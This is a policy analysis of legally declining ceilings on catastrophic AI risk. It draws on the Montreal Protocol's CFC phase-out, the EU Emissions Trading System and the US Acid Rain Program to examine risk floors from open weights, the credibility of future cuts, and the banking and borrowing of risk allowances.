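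Software is probably easier to protect than people are, because a fix costs almost nothing to copy. Protecting people against a new pathogen takes longer and requires physical supplies. But a biological attacker needs supplies too. A model can explain a laboratory method without providing the materials, and companies that make DNA to order can refuse dangerous sequences. Such controls reduce any attacker's chance of success, even after the model's weights are public.

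Controls on chips make it harder to train the largest models and to run many copies, but distillation weakens these controls, and smaller models soon reach the same abilities on ordinary hardware. The controls are therefore better at delaying the spread of a new capability than at containing an old one.

The case for a permanent floor under the risk is that knowledge and copied files do not disappear, while controls on materials have to work in every country and every year. Among millions of actors, some will always be malicious or careless. Defenders also have to keep up with new capabilities while they finish dealing with the old ones.

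These arguments make it quite likely that the risk floor lasts for decades. They don't prove that it lasts for ever, because that would require defences to stop improving, and nobody can know whether they will when the AI in question is several centuries away.

### The natural background rate

Even without AI, humanity would face some risk of extinction. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) calculates how high the natural rate could be, given how long humanity has survived. Modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If the natural extinction rate were 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower.

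If we rule out only rates that would give less than a one in ten chance of surviving so long, we get a lower but less certain limit of 1 in 87,000 a year. Applying the same test to the two million years of the genus *Homo* gives 1 in 870,000 a year.

One objection is that only a species that survived can do this calculation, so the record may make the past look safer than it was. In the simplest of four models of this bias, the limits rise by less than a factor of two. The bias becomes severe only if beings capable of science were very unlikely to appear much earlier than they did, a condition that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider implausible.

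The annual risk of natural extinction is at most 1 in 870,000, and may be far lower. At that upper limit, the chance of natural extinction would be 0.1 percent over 1,000 years and 68 percent over a million. A floor of 1 in 100,000 on annual AI risk would be almost nine times that limit. Humanity's long survival also gives no comparable reassurance about AI, since earlier humans never faced it.

The natural rate suggests where a stricter AI ceiling would stop helping much. Suppose natural hazard is 1 in 870,000 a year. Cutting AI hazard from 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million would then reduce the combined hazard by 42 percent, but another tenfold cut would reduce it by only 7 percent. A regulator might reasonably let the ceiling level off near 1 in 10 million, at least until people find ways to reduce natural risks too.

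### Rules that allow for a floor

Legislators could set separate allowances for developers and for the rest of society. Developers would follow a declining schedule such as A, while the hazard from AI already in wide use would have its own limit of, say, 1 in 100,000 a year. If both limits held, the total risk over the first 1,000 years would be about 2 percent. But nobody can be made to obey the second limit. A government can pay for better defences, but it cannot fine millions of anonymous users. Companies could also move risk out of their own allowance by releasing their models' weights.

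Counting the risk from later diffusion against a developer's allowance would close that loophole. The company would have to cover all of a model's future hazard when it releases the model. Suppose a release adds 1 in 1 million to the yearly hazard. If the addition is permanent, the total is infinite and the company can never release the model. If the added hazard falls by 10 percent a year, the total is 0.001 percent. Schedule A's first-year ceiling would cover 100 such releases, but its ceiling in year 45 would not cover one.

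The charge depends heavily on what would have happened without the release. If a rival would have released an equivalent model four months later, with the same hazard from then on, the company is responsible only for those four months. Its charge then drops by a factor of 30, to about 0.00003 percent. Every company could make this argument, and then no company would be charged for most of the hazard. Distillation would further complicate the calculation, because companies with closed models should arguably be charged for what others learn from their outputs.

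Many of the relevant developers would also be outside the rule. The Next Web reports that a voluntary US framework for reviewing the cyber risk of frontier models does not appear to cover open models so far, and no American rule binds Z.ai at home. Z.ai did hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to complete safety checks, according to eWeek. A charge could also discourage useful releases. AISI notes that open weights allow private hosting and some kinds of safety research, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes them as one of the main ways for poorer countries to gain AI capacity. A fair charge would subtract the benefit to defenders, which is another estimate companies could dispute.

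A ceiling on added risk alone would limit how much developers raise the hazard above what it would be without them. Developers could always comply, however much risk remains from older capabilities. But if regulators update the baseline as capabilities spread, the permitted increases can compound, as they can under the marginal-risk tests that many developers already use. If each release may raise the existing hazard by 10 percent, the hazard could grow almost elevenfold after 25 releases.

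If each year's increase in the yearly hazard is permanent, risk keeps accumulating even when the permitted increases shrink and have a finite total. Suppose schedule A limits these increases instead of the hazard itself. The increases add up to 1 percentage point, so the yearly hazard eventually settles 1 percentage point above where it started. Every century after that carries at least a 63 percent chance of catastrophe.

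Regulators could avoid this by fixing the baseline at the date the rule begins and counting all risk above it each year, including risk from models released long ago. They would then have to estimate how dangerous the world would have been without decades of later AI development, and how much of the risk from millions of private copies to assign to each developer.

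## Ozone phase-outs and emissions caps as precedents

Whatever a declining AI ceiling covers, governments have to keep lowering it for decades, often after the people who agreed to it have left office. Two environmental laws have also set limits that fall over time. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) limits greenhouse gases from power stations, factories, aircraft and ships. Governments tightened the ozone limits until they reached zero, whereas the EU is preparing to slow its later cuts before they take effect.

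### The phase-out of CFCs

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronics. In the upper atmosphere, CFCs release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that blocks most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation.

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) first froze each richer country's consumption of five CFCs at its 1986 level. The limit was to fall to 80 percent of that level in July 1993 and 50 percent in July 1998. Member countries sped up the schedule in London in 1990, as set out in UNEP's *Annex I* (1990), and again in Copenhagen in 1992. The table shows the consumption each version permitted, as a share of the 1986 level.

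| Period | 1987 schedule | London, 1990 | Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1989 to June 1993 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| July to December 1993 | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 1994 | 80% | 100% | 25% |
| 1995 | 80% | 50% | 25% |
| 1996 | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| 1997 | 80% | 15% | 0% |
| 1999 | 50% | 15% | 0% |
| 2000 onwards | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Total, in years of 1986 consumption | Infinite | 6.95 | 5.0 |

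The last row is equivalent to a total allowance, ignoring exemptions. The 1987 schedule had no finite total because its cuts stopped at 50 percent. The London schedule made the total finite, and the Copenhagen schedule reduced it by 28 percent.

The London revisions also loosened one limit by removing the 20 percent cut due in July 1993. This would have allowed an extra 0.3 years' worth of consumption by the end of 1994, which is small compared with the consumption avoided by the earlier end date.

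Countries could change the schedule quickly because the treaty has a special procedure for adjustments. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes a majority of the poorer countries voting and a majority of the richer ones. An adjustment binds every member, including those that voted against it, whereas most treaty changes bind only the countries that ratify them. It normally takes effect six months after official notification. The Copenhagen adjustments took effect on 22 September 1993, according to the *Montreal Protocol Handbook*, ten months after the meeting.

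Developing countries with low CFC consumption followed the London schedule exactly ten years later, without the Copenhagen acceleration. They had to freeze consumption in July 1999 at their 1995–1997 average, then cut it to 50 percent of that average in 2005, 15 percent in 2007 and zero in 2010. Richer countries could keep making some CFCs for them until 2010, and paid into a fund that covered the developing countries' extra costs.

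The zero limit also has an exception for uses that member countries agree are essential. To qualify, a use must be necessary for health, safety or the functioning of society, and have no feasible alternative. Asthma inhalers, the best-known case, still used CFCs as a propellant for years after 1996.

### How substitutes made the cuts possible

The Montreal Protocol's first CFC cuts required little new technology. Spray cans accounted for more than a quarter of world CFC use in the mid-1980s, and cheap hydrocarbon propellants worked in most of them. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. So the 20 percent cut was already achievable when governments signed the treaty, while the 50 percent cut also required changes in foam, refrigeration or cleaning.

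Alternatives to CFCs came sooner than many expected. Electronics companies learned to clean circuit boards with water or plant-based solvents, or to avoid needing to clean them. Chemical companies developed new refrigerants. In 1989, the treaty's technical experts judged that countries could cut CFC use by at least 95 percent by 2000. The London decision to reach zero that year therefore relied on future inventions for only the last few percent.

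The United States also taxed the main CFCs at $1.37 a pound in 1990 and raised the tax to $5.35 by 1995, which made it cheaper for many users to switch. DuPont, the largest producer, had announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. Once companies had invested in substitutes, an earlier end to CFCs could bring them customers.

One group of substitutes, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), are powerful greenhouse gases, though they do not destroy ozone. In Kigali in 2016, member countries agreed to add HFCs to the treaty, with limits set as a share of each country's baseline.

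| Countries | Freeze | Later limits |
|---|---|---|
| Most richer countries | None | 90% in 2019, 60% in 2024, 30% in 2029, 20% in 2034, 15% in 2036 |
| Most poorer countries | 2024 | 90% in 2029, 70% in 2035, 50% in 2040, 20% in 2045 |
| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states | 2028 | 90% in 2032, 80% in 2037, 70% in 2042, 15% in 2047 |

Kigali added a new group of chemicals to the Montreal Protocol, so it required an amendment, which binds only countries that ratify it. Its limits never reach zero, and the group of countries with the latest schedule doesn't have to make its largest cut, from 70 to 15 percent of its baseline, until 31 years after the agreement.

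### The EU emissions cap

The EU ETS issues a limited number of allowances each year, and companies must surrender one for every tonne of greenhouse gas they emit. Since 2013 the cap has fallen by a linear reduction factor, a percentage of a fixed reference amount, so it falls by a fixed number of tonnes each year rather than a fixed share of what is left.

| Years | Factor under current law | Proposed in July 2026 |
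|---|---|---|
| 2005–2012 | None, caps set through national plans | – |
| 2013–2020 | 1.74% | – |
| 2021–2023 | 2.2% | – |
| 2024–2027 | 4.3% | No change |
| 2028–2030 | 4.4% | No change |
| 2031–2035 | 4.4% | 3.7% |
| From 2036 | 4.4% | 1.7%, or 2.7% as a fallback |

The cap would reach zero around 2040 on its present path, according to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026). The Commission considers this unrealistic and stricter than the EU's 2040 climate target requires. Graichen, Gores and colleagues calculate in *Out of balance* (2026) that the cap would come close to zero in 2039 under current rules and in 2048 under the proposal.

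By their figures, the cap for EU countries is 826 million tonnes in 2030. At the current factor, the caps for all later years add up to about 3.6 billion tonnes. Under the proposal, they add up to about 6.1 billion, two thirds more, not counting 250 million additional allowances meant to pay for removing carbon dioxide from the air.

A linear cap becomes harder to meet as it approaches zero, because cutting the same number of tonnes each year removes a growing share of what remains. At the current factor, the cap would fall by about 10 percent in 2031 (the same rate as schedule A), 17 percent in 2035 and 56 percent in 2039. Under schedule B, the power law, the percentage cut shrinks every year.

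At first, the EU's declining emissions cap required very few cuts. By 2014, emissions had already fallen to the 2020 cap of about 1,816 million tonnes, after a recession and the growth of wind and solar power. Allowances cost less than €10 in most years from 2012 to 2017. They first passed €100 in February 2023, after governments tightened the system and gas prices soared. Emissions in the covered sectors have more than halved since 2005, but much of what remains comes from industries such as steel and cement, where clean production is still expensive.

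The 2026 reform isn't law yet. In November, a leaked compromise offered industry more protection from carbon costs (Euronews, *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened*, 2026). On 7 December, the European Parliament gave the reform a first approval, with a more gradual annual reduction (Eunews, *Primo via libera dal Parlamento alla revisione dell'ETS*, 2026). Euronews' *ETS survives key vote but still faces centre-right rebellion* (2026) reports that lawmakers still disagree about how fast industry must pay for its emissions and whether foreign carbon credits should count.

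### Illegal production of CFC-11

By 2010, countries were reporting almost no production of CFC-11, a chemical used mainly to make insulating foam. In May 2018, scientists led by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that the concentration of CFC-11 in the air had fallen only about half as fast since 2012 as it had before. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, or about 25 percent. The likely cause was unreported new production.

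Investigators from an environmental group soon found foam makers in China using CFC-11. In 2019, researchers used data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities stepped up enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions were back to roughly their 2008–2012 level. The breach lasted about seven years, and scientists took almost six of those to detect and report it. Emissions fell within about a year of the first report.

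The treaty's reporting system had missed the breach because it relies on figures from governments. Scientists found it because CFC-11 mixes through the whole atmosphere, where anyone with the right instruments can measure it. Locating the source still required stations downwind of it. An AI company that exceeds its risk ceiling leaves no comparable trace for outsiders to measure.

### Lessons for a stepwise AI ceiling

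The 1987 treaty made its largest cut difficult to cancel. The reduction to 50 percent would take effect unless two thirds of the countries voting, representing at least two thirds of total consumption, decided otherwise. An AI law could likewise make each cut automatic unless a large majority voted to stop it. Under an ordinary review, supporters would need to win a new majority for every cut.

The London decision scheduled a review for 1992 "with the objective of accelerating the reduction schedule". An AI ceiling could have similar reviews a year or two before each cut, with most effort going into the early ones. Under schedule C, which starts at 0.1 percent and halves every five years, making the first cut a year earlier avoids 0.05 percentage points of risk, compared with only 0.003 for the fifth.

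A substitute for a dangerous AI system would be a safer one that does the same job. The AI Futures Project gives the example of algorithms ten times less efficient but safer. A company that adopts them alone loses business to its rivals, but a common limit can make the switch worthwhile for all of them. Once one developer shows that such a method works, regulators have good grounds to tighten the ceiling early. The ceiling should cover every kind of AI catastrophe, because a method that prevents one danger may increase another, as HFCs did when they replaced ozone-depleting chemicals but warmed the climate.

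Binding adjustments would be valuable in an international AI agreement, but they would have to take effect faster than they do under the ozone procedure. The Copenhagen adjustments took effect ten months after the meeting, which would be more than half of an 18-month takeoff.

Exemptions are riskier for AI than for CFCs. Governments might, for instance, exempt a model that defends hospitals and power grids, even though it carries 0.001 percent risk a year. That would be a hundredth of schedule C's ceiling early on, but more than the ceiling from year 36. An exemption should therefore have an end date, and its risk should count towards the total.

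Giving some countries extra time raises the total allowed risk for the same reason. If a second group of countries has its own schedule C but stays at 0.1 percent for ten years before starting it, its total allowance is 2 percent instead of 1. Poorer countries used few CFCs when the treaty began, so their delay did limited damage, but even a country with a small AI industry could cause a global catastrophe.

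### Where the comparison breaks down

Inspectors can count tonnes of a chemical, and nobody had to debate what zero CFC production meant. AI risk assessors have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. If two competent assessors' estimates differ by a factor of ten, the gap is larger than the eightfold cut that schedule C makes through three halvings over 15 years. A company and a regulator could then argue for years about whether the company has met a cut.

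A country can also cut its production of a chemical to zero once every use has a substitute, and then it needs no further cuts. AI risk reaches zero only if no dangerous AI is left anywhere. If people keep using advanced AI, the ceiling has to keep falling forever without reaching zero, and each cut requires more safety work or fewer dangerous systems. The ozone treaty's CFC schedule for richer countries took less than seven years, so it isn't evidence that a government can keep lowering a limit indefinitely.

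The damage from a CFC breach is mostly reversible. The extra CFC-11 will slightly delay the ozone layer's recovery but not prevent it. Most years in which AI risk exceeds its ceiling would pass without a catastrophe, but if one occurs, there may be no chance to correct the breach. Suppose developers exceed schedule A for its first seven years, about as long as the CFC-11 breach lasted. Exceeding it by 25 percent would add 0.13 percentage points to the cumulative hazard. At ten times the ceiling, those seven years alone would carry a cumulative hazard of 5.2 percent, more than five times the allowance for all time.

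Past emissions also persist in a way that past AI risk does not. CFC-11 stays in the air for about 50 years on average, so if past emissions were too high, regulators have to cut future ones further to reach the same concentration on time. People who survive a decade of high AI risk face only the risk in the years ahead, including any from models released during that decade.

Constant limits work better for gases that break down. If emissions of such a gas stay constant, its concentration eventually levels off, because the gas decays as fast as it enters the atmosphere. This is one reason a constant final limit on HFCs can be acceptable. By contrast, the cumulative hazard from a constant annual AI risk ceiling never levels off.

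### Whether later cuts are credible

Politicians can promise steep cuts for a date when somebody else will be in office. Governments have both loosened and tightened the EU ETS, and the tightening in 2023 nearly doubled its factor. But the steepest cuts under the current factor fall in the late 2030s, and the Commission has proposed softening them years before they apply. The same is happening to EU limits on car emissions. The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers scale back 2035 car CO2 reduction targets amid industry pressure* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee voted 48 to 30 to lower the required cut in emissions from new cars in 2035 from 100 to 87.5 percent.

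Companies anticipate the loosening of limits. According to OPIS's *EU ETS Proposal Softens Carbon Cap Cuts*, markets had expected an even lower factor of 3.4 percent before the Commission proposed 3.7. If companies expect a limit to be loosened, they have less reason to invest in meeting it, and their lack of investment later becomes an argument for loosening it. In Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the reform, a group of investment organisations calls policy stability "the cheapest investment stimulus available to the EU". By contrast, companies that expected the CFC limits to hold developed substitutes, which made tighter limits easier to accept.

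AI companies have so far relied mostly on promises that they can change unilaterally. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of dangerous capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The third version (Anthropic, 2026), released on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the new system as more flexible.

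Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the world could become less safe. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's warning that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Gan's model of three competing companies gives this argument some support, because one company's restraint achieves only about 27 percent of the risk reduction of a common rule. But that restraint still reduces risk in the model, which assumes that all three companies are equally safe. Anthropic's argument depends on its rivals being more dangerous, and on its own place at the frontier making them safer or giving it influence over the rules.

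Even if Anthropic was right to make the change, it shows how weak a unilateral promise is. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers think Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic could change its policy without anyone else's vote, and it lists three further versions by the end of May 2026. Under the ozone treaty, by contrast, a country that wanted a looser CFC limit had to persuade most of the others.

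The AI Futures Project's proposed risk limit would be binding law, but the group might relax it if China accelerates. A limit with a stated exception may be more believable than an absolute one that a government would abandon in a race. But with three companies, doubling the limit of 1 percent per company per month for one year, for example, would permit an additional cumulative hazard of 0.36, which is 36 times the total allowance of schedules A, B and C. Companies would also gain from exaggerating China's progress, so such an exception would need independent evidence and a short time limit.

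Delaying cuts threatens long-run survival much less than ending them for good. Suppose that whenever a cut is due under schedule C, there is an even chance that legislators postpone it and all later cuts by five years. Each ceiling then lasts ten years on average instead of five, and the expected total risk doubles to 2 percent. Now suppose that legislators never postpone a cut, but each time one is due, there is a 5 percent chance that they end the decline permanently. There is a 23 percent chance that they do so at one of the first five cuts, which would leave the ceiling at 0.00625 percent a year or higher. The total permitted risk would then grow by at least 1 percentage point every 160 years.

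If the chance of cancellation is 5 percent at every cut, some legislature will eventually end the decline. The ceiling has a positive chance of falling forever only if the chances of cancellation, like the annual risks, add up to a finite total, where each chance assumes that all earlier cuts went ahead. A late cancellation would do little harm for a long time, because the ceiling would be about 1 in 16 million a year by the fifteenth cut.

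The ozone treaty made it safer for its members to cut CFCs by banning trade in them with countries outside the treaty. Staying out meant losing suppliers and customers, and eventually every UN member state joined. An AI agreement could try to do the same by restricting access to advanced chips and leading models for countries that do not accept the ceiling. This would address Anthropic's objection to pausing alone, but only while the members control chips and models that outsiders cannot replace.

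## Saving and borrowing unused risk allowance

Under a yearly ceiling, a developer gets no credit for having been safer than the law required the year before. Legislators could change this by letting developers save unused allowance for a later year, which is also called banking. They could also allow borrowing, which means using a future year's allowance now and accepting a lower limit later. Most emissions markets allow saving, but few allow much borrowing.

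### Why emissions markets allow transfers

Moving allowances between years can lower the cost of meeting a fixed total. Suppose a factory must cut its emissions by 2 tons this year and 8 tons next year. In either year, the first ton costs $10 to remove, the second $20, the third $30 and so on. The cuts cost $390 in all. If the factory cuts 5 tons in each year instead, the same 10 tons cost $300.

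Rubin (1996), in *A Model of Intertemporal Emission Trading, Banking, and Borrowing*, analysed saving and borrowing across a whole market. Firms move allowances between years until cutting one more ton of emissions costs the same in every year, after allowing for interest. If they can both save and borrow, the price of an allowance rises at the rate of interest, and the market meets its total at the lowest discounted cost. Hasegawa and Salant (2015), in their survey *The Dynamics of Pollution Permits*, write that the price rises more slowly if firms want to borrow but can't, and that a planner free to ignore the borrowing limit could then reach the same total more cheaply.

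This result doesn't account for when the pollution does its harm. Kling and Rubin (1997), in *Bankable permits for the control of environmental pollution*, found that firms that can freely move permits between years will often cause too much damage early and too little later, because they discount future costs and so prefer to delay cleaning up. In the simplest case, a given cut costs the same in any year, a given amount of pollution does the same harm, and each year's harm depends only on that year's pollution. The best policy is then an equal cut every year, but firms make small cuts at first and leave the larger ones for later.

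Kling and Rubin's remedy is an exchange rate between years. If firms discount costs at 5 percent a year, a firm that saves one allowance gets 1.05 back a year later, and a firm that borrows one owes 1.05. The rate compounds to 1.63 over ten years, so firms no longer gain by delaying. The remedy works only if the regulator issues the right number of allowances and the harm from an additional ton follows a simple, unchanging pattern. Leiby and Rubin (2001), in *Intertemporal permit trading for the control of greenhouse gas emissions*, derive a similar rate for gases that build up in the air. They acknowledge that setting the rate requires a lot of information, and that a regulator might prefer to set the right limit for each year and ban transfers between years.

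A 5 percent charge would probably be far too low to deter companies from borrowing against future AI risk allowances, because a company that expects a year's lead to decide the market would gladly accept it. If using a unit of risk this year is worth twice as much to the company as using it next year, it has to give up two units of next year's allowance for each unit it borrows.

A risk rule can charge interest on loans, but it should not pay interest on savings, because that would also remove the finite limit on total risk. At 5 percent a year, 0.05 percentage points saved in year 1 would grow to a full point, schedule A's entire allowance, in about 61 years, and would keep growing.

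### The early bank in the US Acid Rain Program

The Acid Rain Program, which began in 1995, capped sulfur dioxide emissions from American power stations. It allowed unlimited saving of unused allowances but no borrowing from future years. The first phase covered the dirtiest plants, and a much tighter second phase covered almost all plants from 2000.

Power companies saved heavily for the second phase. Ellerman and Montero (2005), in *The Efficiency and Robustness of Allowance Banking*, report that the companies saved 11.65 million allowances in the first five years, 30 percent of all those issued, and cut emissions about twice as much as the cap required. Forecasts of the savings had ranged from 2 to 15 million allowances. Using a model, Ellerman and Montero find that the amount saved was reasonably efficient, though many observers thought it was too much, as they themselves once did. The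 companies used about a third of the savings in the next three years.

When natural gas prices rose and emissions went up, companies covered the increase with allowances they had banked from their early cuts, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2015).

Saving allowances also weakened the yearly limit for a long time. *Origin of 2004 Allowable SO2 Emissions Levels*, a table of EPA figures, lists 8.65 million saved allowances on top of 9.54 million new ones, so companies could legally have emitted nearly twice the year's allocation, though they did not come close. EPA's *Acid Rain and Related Programs* (2015) reports that in 2006 they emitted 9.4 million tons against a cap of 9.5 million and still had almost 6.1 million allowances from earlier years. In one part of a later sulfur dioxide programme, companies had so many saved allowances that the cap hardly mattered. EPA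 figures show that they used 73,565 allowances in one year and still had 3.46 million saved, enough for another 47 years at that rate.

The value of saved allowances depends on what later governments do. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) describes how EPA tried to tighten the cap in 2005 by requiring plants in many states to surrender three allowances per ton instead of one. Companies could use saved allowances under the new rule, so the price rose from $273 in the 2004 auction to $703 in 2005. In July 2008 a court struck the rule down, and the price fell from $315 to $115 in a day. By 2012, after new rules had restricted trading between states, the price was $0.56.

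### The EU surplus and its reserve

Companies in the EU emissions market built up a larger surplus with less effort. They carried over 1.75 billion unused allowances from the 2008–2012 trading period, according to the European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026). During that period, they had used about 1.1 billion credits from projects abroad instead of their own allowances. The recession also lowered emissions without any investment in cleaner production.

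The EU created the Market Stability Reserve to absorb the surplus. It has operated since 2019 and leaves existing savings alone, but reduces the supply of new allowances. The size of the surplus determines what happens each year:

| Surplus, in millions of allowances | What the reserve does |
|---|---|
| Above 1,096 | Withholds 24% of the surplus from auctions |
| 833 to 1,096 | Withholds the amount above 833 |
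| 400 to 833 | Nothing |
| Below 400 | Releases 100 for auction |

The surplus was 1,023 million allowances at the end of 2025, so the reserve will withhold about 190 million over the year from September 2026. The surplus is still larger than the 2030 cap for all EU countries.

A rule for cancelling saved allowances can be loosened once companies want them back. Since 2023, the EU has cancelled any allowances above 400 million in its carbon market reserve, removing more than 3 billion. In April 2026, the Commission proposed ending these cancellations. In October, EU governments and the European Parliament agreed to keep them but raise the threshold to 700 million (The Brussels Times, *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool*, 2026). Parliament approved the deal in November by 403 votes to 78 (Votemap, *A higher threshold for cancelling allowances in the ETS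 reserve*).

### Moving risk between years under schedule A

If developers can move risk allowance between years one for one, the total stays the same, but the yearly limit may do little to restrict risk in a given year. Under schedule A, which starts at 0.1 percent and falls 10 percent a year, the ceilings of the first ten years add up to 0.651 percent. A developer that uses half of each saves 0.326 percentage points, about nine times the year 11 ceiling of 0.0349 percent. It could then legally run a hazard of 0.36 percent in year 11, more than three times the limit in year 1.

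| Years of half use | Savings, in percentage points | Next year's ceiling | Savings divided by ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.205 | 0.0590% | 3.5 |
| 10 | 0.326 | 0.0349% | 9.3 |
| 20 | 0.439 | 0.0122% | 36 |
| 50 | 0.497 | 0.000515% | 965 |

In the Acid Rain Program, the bank of unused allowances was at most about 1.2 times the yearly cap that followed. Saved AI risk allowance could become far larger relative to the annual ceiling, because the ceiling keeps falling while the saved amount does not.

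Schedule A limits borrowing because the ceilings for any year and all later years add up to ten times that year's ceiling. A developer could therefore run a hazard of ten times the ceiling for one year, but it would have to run no risk after that.

Concentrating risk in one year may not do any harm, since one year at 0.36 percent is practically as dangerous as ten years at 0.036 percent. Hasegawa and Salant describe a result by Yates and Cronshaw that, under certain conditions, supports allowing transfers between years if the harm from an additional ton of pollution rises only slowly with the amount already emitted. Small risks fit this almost perfectly, because each additional unit of hazard adds nearly the same probability of catastrophe. In theory, trading between years therefore suits catastrophic risk better than it suits most pollution.

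The best argument for keeping a yearly limit is that it gives assessors time to catch mistakes. Suppose the true hazard in year 11 is ten times the estimate, and assessors discover this after six months. By then, a developer at the ordinary ceiling has run a risk of about 0.17 percent, compared with 1.8 percent for a developer using ten years of saved allowance.

Saving unused allowance also raises the risk allowed in later years. The 1 percent total applies only to risk counted from year 1. Someone alive at the start of year 11 faces a future allowance of 0.349 percent if unused allowance lapses, and 0.674 percent if developers have saved half of the first ten years' allowance. The extra safety of the previous decade does not offset that person's higher future risk.

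### The case for saving

A developer already below the ceiling gains nothing under the rule by reducing its risk further unless it can save the unused allowance. Saving also makes large cuts in the ceiling easier to manage. Under schedule C, which starts at 0.1 percent and halves every five years, a developer that runs at 0.09 percent for the first five years saves 0.05 percentage points. If its new safeguards then arrive a year late, it can stay at 0.09 percent through year 6 without breaking the rule.

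Flexibility matters most at a dangerous capability step, such as training the first model that can automate AI research. Suppose the step carries a risk of 0.1 percent. Under schedule A without saving, a developer can legally take the step only in year 1, and only if the developer takes no other risk that year. This would push developers to rush a step they should take slowly. If they can save unused allowance, they can spend years studying weaker systems first and then use what they saved on the dangerous step. This seems to me the strongest reason to allow some saving.

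### The case for borrowing

A risky step now may make later years safer. Suppose that in year 11 a developer's existing systems carry a hazard of 0.03 percent a year. A replacement would cut this to 0.005 percent, but developing it carries a step risk of 0.1 percent. The total for year 11 would be 0.13 percent, so the developer would have to borrow about 0.095 percentage points. It could start repaying in year 12, using the gap between the ceiling and its new hazard, and would finish in year 16.

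Even so, the loan may raise total risk. Without the replacement, the developer would have to withdraw its existing systems in year 13, when the ceiling drops below 0.03 percent. Their total risk in years 11 and 12 would be 0.06 percent, compared with 0.13 percent in year 11 alone if the developer takes the step. Borrowing makes sense if the existing hazard would otherwise continue, for example because it comes from open-weight models that nobody can withdraw but that the new system could defend against. The lower hazard would then offset the risk of the step after four years.

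Developers may also fail to return the allowance they borrow. If the step causes the catastrophe, the developer can never return it, and no later penalty can deter it. A developer that survives may still be unable to return it. In year 11 it could borrow its entire future allowance, but the law would then forbid it from ever running a dangerous system again. A government would probably lift that ban. If it restored the original ceilings from year 12, a developer that had used its full allowance before borrowing could run a total risk of 1.31 percent instead of 1 percent.

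### False savings from optimistic estimates

Monitors in the Acid Rain programme measured the sulfur dioxide leaving each power station, so companies could save allowances only for tons they had not emitted. This held even though companies misjudged how much they would have emitted without the programme. Cheaper rail transport had already brought low-sulfur coal to the Midwest, and the first official auction in 1993 cleared at $131, about half the expected price. In Ellerman and Montero's model, raising or lowering uncontrolled emissions by 20 percent leaves between 11.1 and 12.1 million allowances saved at the end of the first phase. They warn that this stability depends on unusual features of the programme.

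AI risk savings would be the ceiling minus the estimated hazard. Nobody can observe the hazard directly, so the estimate may be wrong. If it is too low, the accounts will show savings that do not correspond to any reduction in risk. The table assumes that assessors estimate the hazard at half of schedule A's ceiling for ten years.

| True hazard compared with the estimate | True balance after ten years |
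|---|---|
| Equal | 0.326 points saved |
| 1.5 times as high | 0.163 points saved |
| Twice as high | Zero |
| 3 times as high | 0.326 points overspent |
| 10 times as high | 2.6 points overspent |

A developer that saved allowance because it underestimated its risk would underestimate that risk by a larger amount when it spent the savings. If its true hazard is ten times its estimate and it spends all its available allowance in year 11, its true hazard that year is 3.6 percent. Its cumulative hazard over the eleven years is 6.9 percent, although by its own estimates it never exceeded its allowance.

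Saving also gives developers more reason to seek low risk estimates. A developer well below the ceiling has little reason to argue about its exact hazard if unused allowance lapses, but if it can save the allowance, every reduction in the estimate leaves it more to use later. Companies would always have an incentive to choose lenient assessors and contest cautious assumptions, even in years when nobody doubts that they comply.

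### Several developers spending at once

Five developers that share schedule A equally and each use half their share for ten years also save 0.326 percentage points in total. If one then uses its full share for year 11 and all its savings, while the others keep using half their shares, the industry's hazard that year is 0.086 percent, about 2.5 times the ceiling. If all five use their full shares and savings, it is 0.36 percent, more than ten times the ceiling.

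The five companies may well want to use their saved risk allowance in the same year. Leading companies tend to reach similar capabilities within months of each other, and a company that sees a rival use its savings on a dangerous step has a reason to follow. A regulator who assumed that the companies would act independently could badly underestimate that year's risk.

### Limits on saving

Regulators can keep some of the benefit of saving while limiting how much it raises the hazard in any single year. The table shows what a developer could do in year 11 under schedule A after using half its allowance each year for ten years.

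| Rule | Usable savings, in percentage points | Highest hazard in year 11 | Multiple of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on saving | 0.326 | 0.361% | 10.3 |
| Savings lose 20 percent a year | 0.097 | 0.131% | 3.8 |
| Savings expire after three years | 0.065 | 0.100% | 2.9 |
| Eight saved units buy one | 0.041 | 0.076% | 2.2 |
| Savings capped at the current year's ceiling | 0.035 | 0.070% | 2.0 |
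| No saving | 0 | 0.035% | 1.0 |

The eight-for-one rate has a precedent. When EPA moved some states into a stricter programme for nitrogen oxides, it converted saved allowances at an expected rate of eight old ones to one new one, according to the consultancy MJB&A. A fixed rate works for a single rule change but not for a ceiling that falls forever. After using half its allowance every year for fifty years, the developer could still exceed schedule A's ceiling more than a hundredfold.

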